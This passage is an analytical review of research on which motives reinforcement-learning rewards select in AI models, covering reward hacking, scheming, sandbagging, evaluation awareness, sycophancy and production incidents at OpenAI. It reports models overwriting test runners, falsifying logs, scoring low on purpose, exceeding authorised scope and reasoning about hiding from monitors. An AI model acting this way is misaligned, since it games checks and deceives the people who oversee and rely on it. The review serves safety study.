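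Filtering the data for visible traces of a trait is therefore not enough, and it also requires knowing which trait to look for. Egan and colleagues instead look for the trait in the weight changes. They fine-tune one base model separately on several datasets from the same teacher, assuming that the hidden trait changes the weights in nearly the same way each time, while the changes from useful skills vary. If $\bar\Delta$ is the average weight change and $S$ is the covariance matrix of the changes across datasets, their estimate of the trait's direction is proportional to $S^{-1}\bar\Delta$. Suppose a skill has an average change of 10 with a variance of 25, and the trait has an average change of 1 with a variance of 0.01. If the two vary independently, the formula gives the skill a score of $10/25 = 0.4$ and the trait a score of $1/0.01 = 100$. In tests with animal preferences, the method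 found the trait without researchers specifying it, and removing that direction suppressed the preference with almost no loss of performance on the tasks. The formula returns a direction even when there is no hidden trait, so a developer still has to amplify that direction in the model and see what changes.

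## Models and experiments on which motives a reward selects

A reward depends only on what a model does, whatever its reasons. Suppose a robot earns a point each time it puts litter in a bin. It might aim for a clean floor, for the approval of the person who presses the reward button, or for the button press itself. If all three aims lead to the same actions in every training episode, they earn the same rewards, so the rewards carry no information about which aim the robot has. The aims lead to different actions only in new situations, such as when the robot can reach the button.

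A *motive*, or aim, is a pattern in the model's computation that favours actions the model predicts will lead to some result. Talking about motives helps to predict behaviour, but doesn't imply that the network has a separate part for each motive.

### Reward as reinforcement and reward as a goal

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that reinforcement learning doesn't generally produce agents whose main goal is reward. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. In his account, a reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations. If a robot picks up litter because it recognises litter and reaches for it, training strengthens the recognising and reaching. Thoughts about reward played no part in that action, so there is little reason to expect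 training to strengthen them.

The essay originally claimed that reward reinforces whatever computation came before it. Turner withdrew this as a general claim in November 2022, and in 2023 he limited the essay to policy-gradient methods and similar algorithms. The correction matters because a gradient step changes whichever weights would make the action more likely, whether or not they helped produce it.

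Turner argues that selecting for high reward needn't produce agents that seek reward, because training selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If the robot earns a point only at a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training also selects for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected humans for passing on their genes without making this their main aim. But this doesn't show that reward-seeking is unlikely, because a reward-seeker would do as well in training as agents with these other aims.

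Turner also argues that a robot that already cares about litter would avoid pressing its own reward button, because pressing it would change what the robot cares about. The argument requires the concern for litter to form first. Language models have read about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins, and Turner said that he had not yet analysed that case. A forum question, *When is reward ever the optimization target*, describes a broader objection from the writer Gwern, who holds that reward is the target for a wide range of reinforcement-learning algorithms.

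### The behavioural selection model

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, treat these outcomes as cases of one rule: a motive gains influence to the extent that it causes behaviour that leads training to strengthen that motive. They define influence counterfactually, as the degree to which a motive is responsible for the model's actions. How much influence a motive gains also depends on how plausible it was to begin with, which they call an implicit prior.

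Their main example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a score from a reward model. Wanting to pass the correct tests isn't enough to earn the most reward, because some tests are wrong and the reward model has preferences of its own. Three kinds of motive can earn the maximum:

- A *fitness-seeker* aims for reward or for something else closely tied to gaining influence.
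- A *schemer* has some other long-term goal and earns reward because that helps it to reach deployment, where it can pursue the goal.
- A *kludge* is a mixture of narrower motives, such as passing tests and pleasing the reward model, that together produce the best-scoring behaviour.

Mallen and Shlegeris compare their model loosely to Bayesian inference. For a rough illustration, we can apply the formula for the ideal policy under a KL penalty to motives instead of outputs. The formula multiplies each motive's starting weight by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the average reward the motive earns, and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose the tests are wrong in 5% of episodes, and a model that solves the task as intended fails those episodes.

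| Motive | Average reward | Starting weight | Weight at $\beta = 0.05$ | Weight at $\beta = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solve the task as intended | 0.95 | 90% | 76.8% | 5.7% |
| Pass the tests by any means | 1.00 | 9% | 20.9% | 84.9% |
| Seek reward | 1.00 | 1% | 2.3% | 9.4% |

With a weak penalty, a flaw in one episode out of twenty nearly eliminates the intended motive. The other two motives earn the same reward, so their ratio stays at nine to one at every $\beta$. Real training doesn't apply this formula to motives, and it can favour one of two motives that earn the same reward if the weights that support it are easier to change.

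The priors therefore matter a lot, and Mallen and Shlegeris list several that favour different motives. A single general motive may take fewer parameters to represent than many narrow ones, which favours fitness-seekers and schemers. Many different long-term goals would lead to scheming, which favours schemers. Narrow habits need less reasoning, which favours kludges. Nobody has measured how strong these effects are, so the model is more useful for organising the arguments than for predicting which motives training will produce.

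Pre-training also makes some motives more likely than others before reward training begins. Rewards act only on behaviour that the model samples, so many current models probably finish training without learning hacks that would have been rewarded. Mallen and Shlegeris therefore expect motives that earn less than the maximum reward to keep some influence on behaviour.

### A toy model of reward-seeking

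*Physics of RL* (2026) turns part of this argument into equations. It defines a reward-seeker as a model that habitually reasons about wanting reward across many environments and then acts on that reasoning. In one environment, let $q$ be the share of attempts that involve such reasoning. The average reward is

$$\bar r = q\,s_R + (1-q)\,s_L$$

where $s_R$ is the average reward of attempts with the reasoning and $s_L$ that of attempts without it. The essay calls these the reward-seeking skill and the local skill. Their difference, $s_R - s_L$, is the *skill gap*.

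Suppose the model reasons about reward in 1% of its attempts, with $s_R = 0.6$ and $s_L = 0.3$. Attempts with this reasoning score about 0.3 above average, so training makes them more common. The other 99% of attempts give the model practice at the task itself. If the local skill catches up before reward-seeking becomes common, reward-seeking stops spreading. The outcome depends on each skill's *learnability*, or how much it improves with a given amount of practice. Reward-seeking can also come to dominate without an initial advantage if its skill improves fast enough.

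The third ingredient is *transfer*, or how much practice in one environment helps in another. Suppose there are 51 environments, and practice at reward-seeking in one is worth a fifth as much in each of the others. If a model gets one unit of practice in each environment, its reward-seeking skill in every environment improves as if it had received $1 + 50\times 0.2 = 11$ units there. A local skill that doesn't transfer gets only one unit. More diverse training can therefore favour reward-seeking, because working out what a grader wants could be useful in every environment, unlike a trick for one type of task. Turner had suggested in 2022 that a broad curriculum might reinforce reward-based thinking from many tasks at once.

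The *critical diversity* is the smallest number of environments at which reward-seeking wins. Each tenfold cut in the initial share of reward-seeking raises the critical diversity by roughly the same factor. Simulations with up to 10,000 varied environments gave the same qualitative result, as long as reward-seeking gave an advantage on average and transferred at least as well as local skills.

The conclusion depends mostly on those conditions, and *Physics of RL* doesn't test whether they hold for language models. It also assumes that every attempt either is or isn't reward-seeking, that transfer from different environments adds up, and that getting better at the task without thinking about reward doesn't help when the model does think about reward. The last assumption is especially doubtful, since a model that reasons about its grader still needs to write working code. *Physics of RL* notes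 that dropping this assumption in the obvious way would make reward-seeking win more easily.

One reader also pointed out that the model leaves out how hard each skill is to learn and use, which might favour either side, and that broad usefulness doesn't distinguish reward-seeking from ordinary abilities, because arithmetic also helps in many environments. The essay proposes a test in which researchers give language models a known skill gap, raise the initial share of reward-seeking by supervised fine-tuning, and train them on different numbers of environments.

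### Goals learned in sequence

A simpler experiment shows how earlier training can determine which motive an agent learns when a later reward fits more than one. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained small agents to find an object in a maze, such as a red cross. If the red cross is the only object, an agent that aims for red things earns the same reward as one that aims for crosses. They trained 12 agents on one object each, then trained copies of them on a second object, which gave 108 agents in all. They tested every agent in mazes with two objects, running 100 episodes for each of 276 pairs.

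Training did not constrain these choices, but most of them were consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, so that the difference between two scores predicted how often the agent would choose one over the other. For pairs left out of the fitting, the scores predicted the more popular object 89.73% of the time. Agents' choices generally depended more on shape than colour, in line with a known tendency of image-processing networks. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for features that the second goal lacked.

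To predict these preferences from the training history, Brown and Young represent an agent by a short list of feature values, $w$. An object has a list $\phi$ with ones for its own colour and shape and zeros elsewhere, and its value to the agent is $\phi\cdot w$. Training raises the goal's value to a fixed level, $1/\tau$. If all features are equally easy to learn, the change is

$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \frac{1/\tau - \phi\cdot w}{\|\phi\|^2}\,\phi$$

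For example, if the fixed level is 4 and all values start at zero, training on a red cross gives red and cross a value of 2 each. A red ring is then already worth 2 because it is red, so a second stage of training on red rings adds only 2 more, split between red and ring.

| Training | Red | Cross | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross, then red ring | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Red ring only | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Both agents finished training on the same reward, but when they have to choose between a black cross and a black ring, the first picks the cross about 73% of the time and the second picks the ring about 88% of the time. The example also reproduces two effects that Brown and Young observed, in which a shared feature becomes stronger and holds back the learning of a new one.

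The full model can give some features more weight than others. It has 57 fitted parameters for 298 agents, some of which were trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze. When fitted only to agents trained in one stage, it predicted the preferences of agents trained in two. A version that used only the last stage did worse, but one that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well as the full model, so order explained only a small part of the variation. The evidence comes from one type of network in one type of maze, with one random seed per training history, and a language model's motives may not break down into features as neatly.

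### Reward hacking and wider misconduct

For language models, the main question has been whether learning to cheat on one task makes a model misbehave on others. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that it can. MacDiarmid and colleagues trained models on coding environments from Anthropic's production training in which cheating was possible. The models had learned about the cheats either from their prompts or from synthetic documents added to earlier training. Once they learned to cheat, they also misbehaved elsewhere, including by sabotaging work, cooperating with malicious users, and pretending to be aligned. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (Yudelson and Ivanov, 2026) describes the results as strong and consistent across the evaluations, and lists three remedies that worked: preventing the cheating, adding varied safety training, and changing the training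 prompt.

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce this with four open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters. They used programming problems with three built-in loopholes, such as exiting with a success code before the tests ran. When the prompt described the hacks but included a request not to use them, the models still learned to hack under most settings. When the models' only information about the hacks came from 70,000 synthetic documents, the two Olmo models learned to hack but the two GPT-OSS models didn't.

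Wider misconduct was much less consistent. The table gives results for runs that learned hacking after reading the documents. The overall score is an average over several tests.

| Run | Overall misalignment | Frame Colleague test | Monitor Disruption test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first seed | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, second seed | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| Olmo 32B, first seed | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
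| Olmo 32B, second seed | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

Most of the increase came from one test, and the reward for hacking wasn't the only cause. Golechha and colleagues also trained models in the same way with the loopholes closed. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo model still drifted somewhat towards misalignment, which makes the increase in its most misaligned run less clearly significant. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, the increase over the run with closed loopholes was significant. Unlike in Anthropic's study, the documents alone raised the score of two models before any reinforcement learning, so comparing these two models only before and after training would overstate the effect of the reward.

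Yudelson and Ivanov left out the documents. They trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B by reinforcement learning on a wider range of coding environments, many of which needed different hacks. Both models learned to cheat often. GPT-OSS sometimes wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning, and found that it could replace the program that ran the tests with one that always reported success. But on the tests from Anthropic's study, both models had failure rates around zero, except that Kimi sometimes failed Monitor Disruption, as it had before training.

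Their models also behaved less like general reward-seekers than one might expect. In one test, a model could get more reward by finding the file with the reward function and exploiting a flaw in it. The model rarely found the file, but exploited the flaw when it did. It often didn't look hard for such opportunities. Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models mainly learned a set of hacks and a slight tendency to use them. This is some evidence that diverse training doesn't produce strong reward-seeking, but almost all the environments involved software, so they may not have been diverse enough to test the toy model fairly.

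These studies suggest that learning to hack doesn't reliably produce a broadly misaligned model. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that the synthetic documents may have linked hacking to a malicious character. Golechha and colleagues propose that more varied hacks would lead to a more general motive and more misconduct, but the runs with more varied hacks produced less misconduct. That comparison is weak because the models, documents and training settings also differed. Both of Yudelson and Ivanov's models became broadly misaligned after supervised training on insecure code, so an incapacity for broad misconduct can't explain the result.

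### Inoculation prompting

The prompt used in training can change what a model learns from the same outputs. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned models on examples of unwanted behaviour with prompts that asked for it. In one case, the prompts requested code that passes the given tests but fails on other inputs. When tested without such a request, the models showed less of the unwanted behaviour than after ordinary training and kept most of the skills they were supposed to learn. The method worked in four settings, and prompts that drew out the behaviour more strongly before training were better at reducing it afterwards.

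One reason may be that supervised training takes smaller steps on text that is already likely. If the request raises the probability of a hack from 1% to 90%, the step shrinks from 0.99 to 0.1, so there is less change to carry over to other prompts.

This explanation can't hold in reinforcement learning, where asking for hacks makes the model produce more of them, which training then reinforces. Golechha and colleagues found that models learned hacking fastest when the prompt asked for it. If inoculation helps there, it more likely works by changing the motive that hacking strengthens, since a model that hacks with permission is following instructions rather than breaking them. Mallen and Shlegeris likewise describe the method as bringing the instructions into line with what the reward favours, so that instruction-following can survive training.

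The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Anthropic's study found that inoculation reduced the wider misconduct. Golechha and colleagues compared six prompts on the smaller Olmo model and got unclear results. On two tests, misconduct rates were highest after training with inoculation prompts. Yudelson and Ivanov tried the reverse by telling their models that hacking was a sign of misalignment and completely unacceptable. Hacking dropped for a while and then returned, but wider misconduct didn't appear. The models never mentioned the warning in their reasoning, so they may have learned to ignore it rather than disobey it.

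Inoculation may also hide a problem instead of preventing it. Earlier work had found that models trained on insecure code misbehaved less in standard tests if the system prompt during training was "You are a malicious, evil assistant". *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 models trained this way still misbehaved under some system prompts, including harmless ones. A developer who tests such a model only with its default prompt could miss this.

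A related method changes the prompt between sampling and training. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* (2026) generates outputs with prompts that discourage misbehaviour, then computes the update as if those prompts had allowed it. Models trained this way learned less of four unwanted behaviours from the same flawed rewards: writing for the evaluation criteria at the expense of quality, adding special cases to pass incorrect tests, overwriting the evaluation code, and flattering users.

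### Hacking learned from correct answers

Training can increase reward hacking even when every training example ends in an honest solution. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), researchers generated solutions with a prompt that encouraged hacking, discarded every solution that hacked, and trained the model on the rest without the encouragement. The model then hacked more. The researchers attribute this to the reasoning before the honest answers, which focused more on hacking than usual and which training made more likely along with the answers.

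The visible reasoning may not explain the whole effect. The researchers found that half of the reasoning texts mentioned a test case, 32% stated an intention to pass the tests, and 20% noted that one of the tests was wrong. The set-up also resembles the number experiments on subliminal learning, so some of the tendency to hack could have been transferred through texts that didn't mention tests.

Even a perfect check of final answers doesn't ensure that training strengthens the motive the developer wants, because the check accepts an honest solution whatever reasoning comes before it. Grading the reasoning too might help, but only against motives that are visible in the text.

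### Measuring selection directly

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) measured how much selection contributes to changes in motive in one family of methods. Consistency training trains a model to give answers that agree with each other, often by generating several answers, choosing one by some score, and fine-tuning the model on it. Africa and Mani first trained open models to misbehave in one of four ways, such as reward hacking or *sycophancy*, which here means confirming a user's wrong answer. They then applied seven consistency methods and measured the change.

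Let $\eta(s)$ be the probability that an answer with score $s$ is misaligned. If a method draws $k$ answers to a prompt and keeps the highest-scoring one, the probability that it keeps a misaligned answer is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\eta(S_{(k)})\big]$$

where $S_{(k)}$ is the highest of the $k$ scores. Choosing among more answers raises the expected top score, so it increases misalignment if $\eta$ rises with the score and reduces it if $\eta$ falls. If $\eta$ is flat, selection has no effect, however many answers there are to choose from.

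In most cases the curve was nearly flat, varying by less than 10 percentage points. For one method applied to a 70-billion-parameter reward-hacking model, between 47% and 56% of answers were misaligned at every score level, so always choosing an answer from the best level could have changed the rate by at most 9 points. Yet alignment often changed by much more. In tests with an 8-billion-parameter model, two methods reduced reward hacking by 22 and 17 points when they generated only one answer and so had nothing to select from.

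Selection therefore wasn't the main cause of the reduction in reward hacking. Africa and Mani attribute the reduction mostly to the training texts, which differed in content and style from what the misaligned model usually wrote. They say a complete causal account is still missing.

Sycophancy was an exception. Training on the single most likely answer to each prompt, with no scoring, lowered it by 0.7 points on average. Choosing the answer in which the model was most confident raised it by 4.2 points, and having the model revise its own answer raised it by 7.8. This suggests that scoring and revision favour sycophancy, although the paired difference from single-answer training was significant for only one consistency method. The increase also occurred mainly in base models and was nearly absent in models already trained to follow instructions.

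The result shows that a change in alignment after a selection step may have come from something other than the selection. Training on one unselected answer is a useful control for this, much as random rewards are for reinforcement learning. The result doesn't show that rewards in reinforcement learning select weakly, because it comes from methods that fine-tune on selected texts and don't use a policy gradient.

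### Telling motives apart

On this evidence, a reward constrains motives only loosely. It works against a motive that often scores worse than an available alternative, such as the intended motive when the tests are faulty. Among motives that score equally well, which one the model learns depends on the base model, earlier training and the prompt. These factors matter less when the training situations are more varied, because two motives are then less likely to lead to the same actions in all of them.

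Developers can add situations designed to separate particular motives. Mallen and Shlegeris describe *honest tests*, in which developers credibly offer a model high reward for doing something harmful or unproductive. A reward-seeker accepts, even if it knows the developers will then try to remove the tendency. Retraining or discarding the models that accept would make reward-seeking less successful than the training rewards alone suggest. But a schemer that wants to reach deployment has a reason to refuse, and a model with the intended motive would also refuse, so the test doesn't separate those two.

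## What developers have reported from production training

A production run is much harder to analyse than a controlled experiment. Developers combine many rewards with several kinds of training, and they often train new models partly on older models' outputs. They rarely repeat a run with one reward removed. When they trace an unwanted behaviour to a reward, they usually rely on comparisons between model versions, score logs and their knowledge of what changed.

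### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version of the model on Monday.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model update that combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably made this worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. Memory also increased sycophancy in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

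Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. A made-up example shows how such tests can mislead. Suppose the primary reward scores a candid reply 0.2 higher than a flattering one, and two changes each reduce this margin by 0.12. Either change alone leaves a margin of 0.08 in favour of candour, but both together give flattery an advantage of 0.04. If the base model produces the two replies equally often, the formula for the ideal policy under a KL penalty gives these results at $\beta = 0.05$:

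| Changes made | Margin for candour | Candid replies |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | +0.20 | 98% |
| Either one | +0.08 | 83% |
| Both | −0.04 | 31% |

If one of the changes is the ratings reward, adding it alone lowers candour by 15 points, but adding it when the other change is already in place lowers candour by 52 points. The effect of adding the reward therefore depends on what else is in the update.

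OpenAI observed that sycophancy rose with the update, and the previous version gave more balanced replies. This is good evidence that something in the update caused the problem. The explanation involving the two rewards is less certain, because OpenAI calls it an early assessment and doesn't report a run that kept the other changes but left out the ratings.

OpenAI's tests before release did not catch the model's sycophancy. Offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. But OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs ratings, so their results could have the same bias towards agreeable answers as the new reward. None of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well.

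OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking launches over behaviour or personality problems, even when user trials look good. It also planned an optional early test phase for users. In a shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also promised to refine its training techniques and system prompts.

### The goblin habit

OpenAI investigated why its models kept mentioning goblins. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increase was larger still with GPT-5.4. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) attributes much of the increase to "Nerdy", a personality setting users could select. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so they were about 78 times as frequent per response with Nerdy as without it.

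This difference alone doesn't show that the reward was responsible, because the Nerdy system prompt asked for playful language. OpenAI therefore compared outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with other outputs on the same tasks. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. OpenAI doesn't report how much higher the scores were, which would help show how strongly the reward favoured these words.

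Training applied the reward only with the Nerdy prompt, but creature mentions also rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without it. This would be expected if training raised the words' scores about equally with and without the prompt, since adding 1 to a rare word's score multiplies its probability by about 2.7, whether it started at 1% or 0.01%. The empirical neural tangent kernel would predict this if the gradients for the two kinds of prompt overlap strongly, but OpenAI does not report measuring the overlap.

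The habit could also spread through model outputs reused as training data. OpenAI found many examples mentioning goblins and gremlins in the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with unusual numbers of references to raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4. Its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause, so it is unclear from this increase how much came from copied text and how much from rewards.

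OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. In the instructions for Codex, its coding agent, it also told GPT-5.5 not to use those words. The causal claim is more convincing than the one about GPT-4o because of the audit of scores, but OpenAI again reports no run without the reward. If a later model trained without the reward and on filtered data mentions fewer goblins, that won't show which change was responsible.

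### Reasoning about graders in o3's training

Training can also change how a model reasons about being tested. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, examined checkpoints from part of o3's reinforcement learning, before any safety training. In alignment tests, the share of samples in which the model reasoned that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, even though the training included no alignment environments. In capability tests, the share stayed at zero.

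A wider category, which their March 2026 post calls *metagaming*, rose in both kinds of test. It covers any reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario in the prompt. For example, the model speculated about hidden tests and about whether a monitor could see it running code. In one case it wrote, "we only care about grade for this conversation." It also searched some environments for a grader it assumed existed.

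In a task where the model could falsify a safety log, metagaming increased while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the rise. Incentives did matter, since various measures of evaluation awareness rose over training when the researchers told the model that a high score on a quiz would block its deployment, but didn't rise significantly when they told it that a low score would.

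Metagaming became more common during reinforcement learning, but the researchers don't report an otherwise identical run with a different reward, so they haven't shown that the reward caused the increase. More recent OpenAI runs showed the same trend, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one run. The increase could still come from the tasks or from the training algorithm, which can amplify existing habits even when rewards are random.

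Later training had mixed effects. The table compares the last checkpoint from this part of training with the released o3.

| Test | Metagaming | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Falsely claiming to finish an impossible coding task | 62.1% → 58.3% | not given |
| Deliberately scoring low on a quiz | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |
| Falsifying a log | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |

The improvement in the bottom row may mean that the model learned to act well for better reasons, or that it stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight. The researchers were still working on a way to tell these apart.

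### Cheating and the measured ability of GPT-5.6 Sol

When a model exploits the scoring of a test, its score no longer clearly measures what training taught it. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, ran into this problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of software task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The estimate for Sol depended on how METR treated the attempts in which it detected cheating.

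| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. Sol's detected cheating rate was the highest of any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR notes that the wording of prompts and tasks can also affect how often a model cheats.

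METR didn't attribute the cheating to a particular reward or compare models trained with different rewards. It was somewhat reassured that Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. If a later model showed much less misconduct, METR would worry that the model had learned to avoid detection.

### Does reward hacking show that models want reward?

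Sol's cheating was varied and sometimes elaborate, which a desire for high scores would explain well. In Anthropic's experiments, models that learned to hack also misbehaved in other ways, which suggests that learning to hack can change more than one habit. But a model can cheat without thinking about reward. For example, it may have learned to mark difficult tests as skipped because training rewarded that action, as Turner's account of reinforcement would predict.

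Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, argue that reward hacking and reward-seeking don't imply each other. They define reward-seeking as acting on beliefs about what a grader rewards, and they measure it by changing those beliefs. They fine-tune two copies of a model on invented articles and textbooks. In one set of documents, graders reward a feature $f$, such as a compact form of Python loop, while another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. In the other set, the preferences are reversed. The measure is

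$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

where $G$ is what the grader prefers and $D$ is what the other authority prefers. If the first copy uses the compact form 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 points. A model that follows the other authority has a negative gap. Setting the two against each other helps to rule out the possibility that the documents only made $f$ more familiar, or led the model to think that everyone wanted it.

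The grader gap tended to grow across checkpoints from o3's reinforcement learning, while the gaps between other authorities stayed small. The late checkpoint's honesty also depended much more on what it believed graders rewarded. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to hack. The one based on GPT-OSS-120B had a gap of 86 points on the loop feature, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The one based on Kimi K2.5 changed far less.

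Hacking alone is therefore weak evidence of a desire for reward, but extensive hacking can accompany strong reward-seeking. This needn't conflict with Yudelson and Ivanov's finding that hackers built on the same two base models often made little effort to find new opportunities, because a model may follow a grader's known preference without working hard to discover an unknown one. The gap can't show whether a model values the grader's approval for its own sake or uses it to protect another goal. It also doesn't show how much of the tendency came from rewards, since the unmodified GPT-OSS model already had a gap of 33 points.

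### GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests, it went beyond the permitted task without checking with the user.

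OpenAI had described the model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within scope, after changes that ranged from the pre-training data to the grading in reinforcement learning. The improvement evidently didn't carry over reliably to the next version. Because OpenAI made those changes together, outsiders can't tell which of them produced the improvement.

One possible cause is a conflict between rewards. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the new model had become less likely to stop before finishing a task, and that Jain had difficulty balancing persistence with staying in scope. Suppose a model finishes 60% of tasks if it stays within its limits and 90% if it ignores them, and each finished task earns 1 point. To discourage the model from ignoring its limits, the penalty must average more than 0.3 points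 per task. If graders notice only a tenth of violations, the penalty for each one they notice must exceed 3 points. A penalty that large might also make the model give up whenever it is unsure what the user allows.

This is only an illustration, since OpenAI hasn't publicly identified a reward that caused the deceptive behaviour or reported a training run without such a reward. OpenAI planned to investigate the cause, but news reports up to mid-October gave neither a cause nor a new release date. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI will keep the same base model for later versions and use reinforcement learning that rewards the correct behaviour.

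### Records that would help outsiders

In another case, OpenAI discovered that some of its graders had accidentally been able to read models' private reasoning, which could teach a model to hide its intentions. It reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant, but not GPT-5.4 Thinking, and found no effect on a measure of how much the reasoning reveals about the model's behaviour. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly accepts OpenAI's conclusion that the effect was probably small, but points out that the measurements could have missed a rare change.

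Redwood Research suggests measuring such cases by the average change in reward when the grader can see the reasoning, divided by the standard deviation of the reward. If this ratio were one ten-thousandth, by the review's rough rule, 10 million episodes would change the reasoning about as much as 1,000 episodes in which the reasoning decided the whole reward. The rule assumes a plain policy gradient with small steps. Using it also requires the number of episodes, which developers treat as commercially sensitive.

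Other records would answer different parts of the question.

| Record | What outsiders could estimate |
|---|---|
| Each reward's weight, and its scores for outputs with and without the behaviour | How strongly the reward favoured the behaviour |
| Behaviour at saved checkpoints, under several prompts | When the behaviour appeared and how far it spread |
| Sources of the fine-tuning texts | How much the model could have copied from earlier models |
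| Repeated runs without the reward, with several random seeds | The counterfactual effect of the reward |

A developer could save compute on repeated runs by starting each one from the last checkpoint before it added the reward. To study two changes in an update like GPT-4o's, it would need at least four versions: one with neither change, two with one change each, and one with both.

Publishing the scoring rule would be easier, though less informative. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, a Romanian article relaying Fortune's reporting, describes how Brad Knox of the University of Texas at Austin and two co-authors examined the scoring of an OpenAI test in which agents had cheated. An agent that couldn't answer got the same failing mark whether it admitted this or was caught cheating, so trying to cheat couldn't lower its mark. Knox thinks this was probably one reason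 for the behaviour. The rule shows that the agents had an incentive to cheat, but not how strongly earlier training had taught them to respond to it.

In September 2026, OpenAI began to publish reports of concerning behaviour under a voluntary scheme, described in its *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. The value of such reports depends partly on who chooses what goes into them. Redwood Research found the evidence on graders reasonable if readers trust OpenAI, but not convincing if they assume that the company reports selectively. OpenAI also had the legal right to block METR's conclusions about risk if they relied on non-public information.
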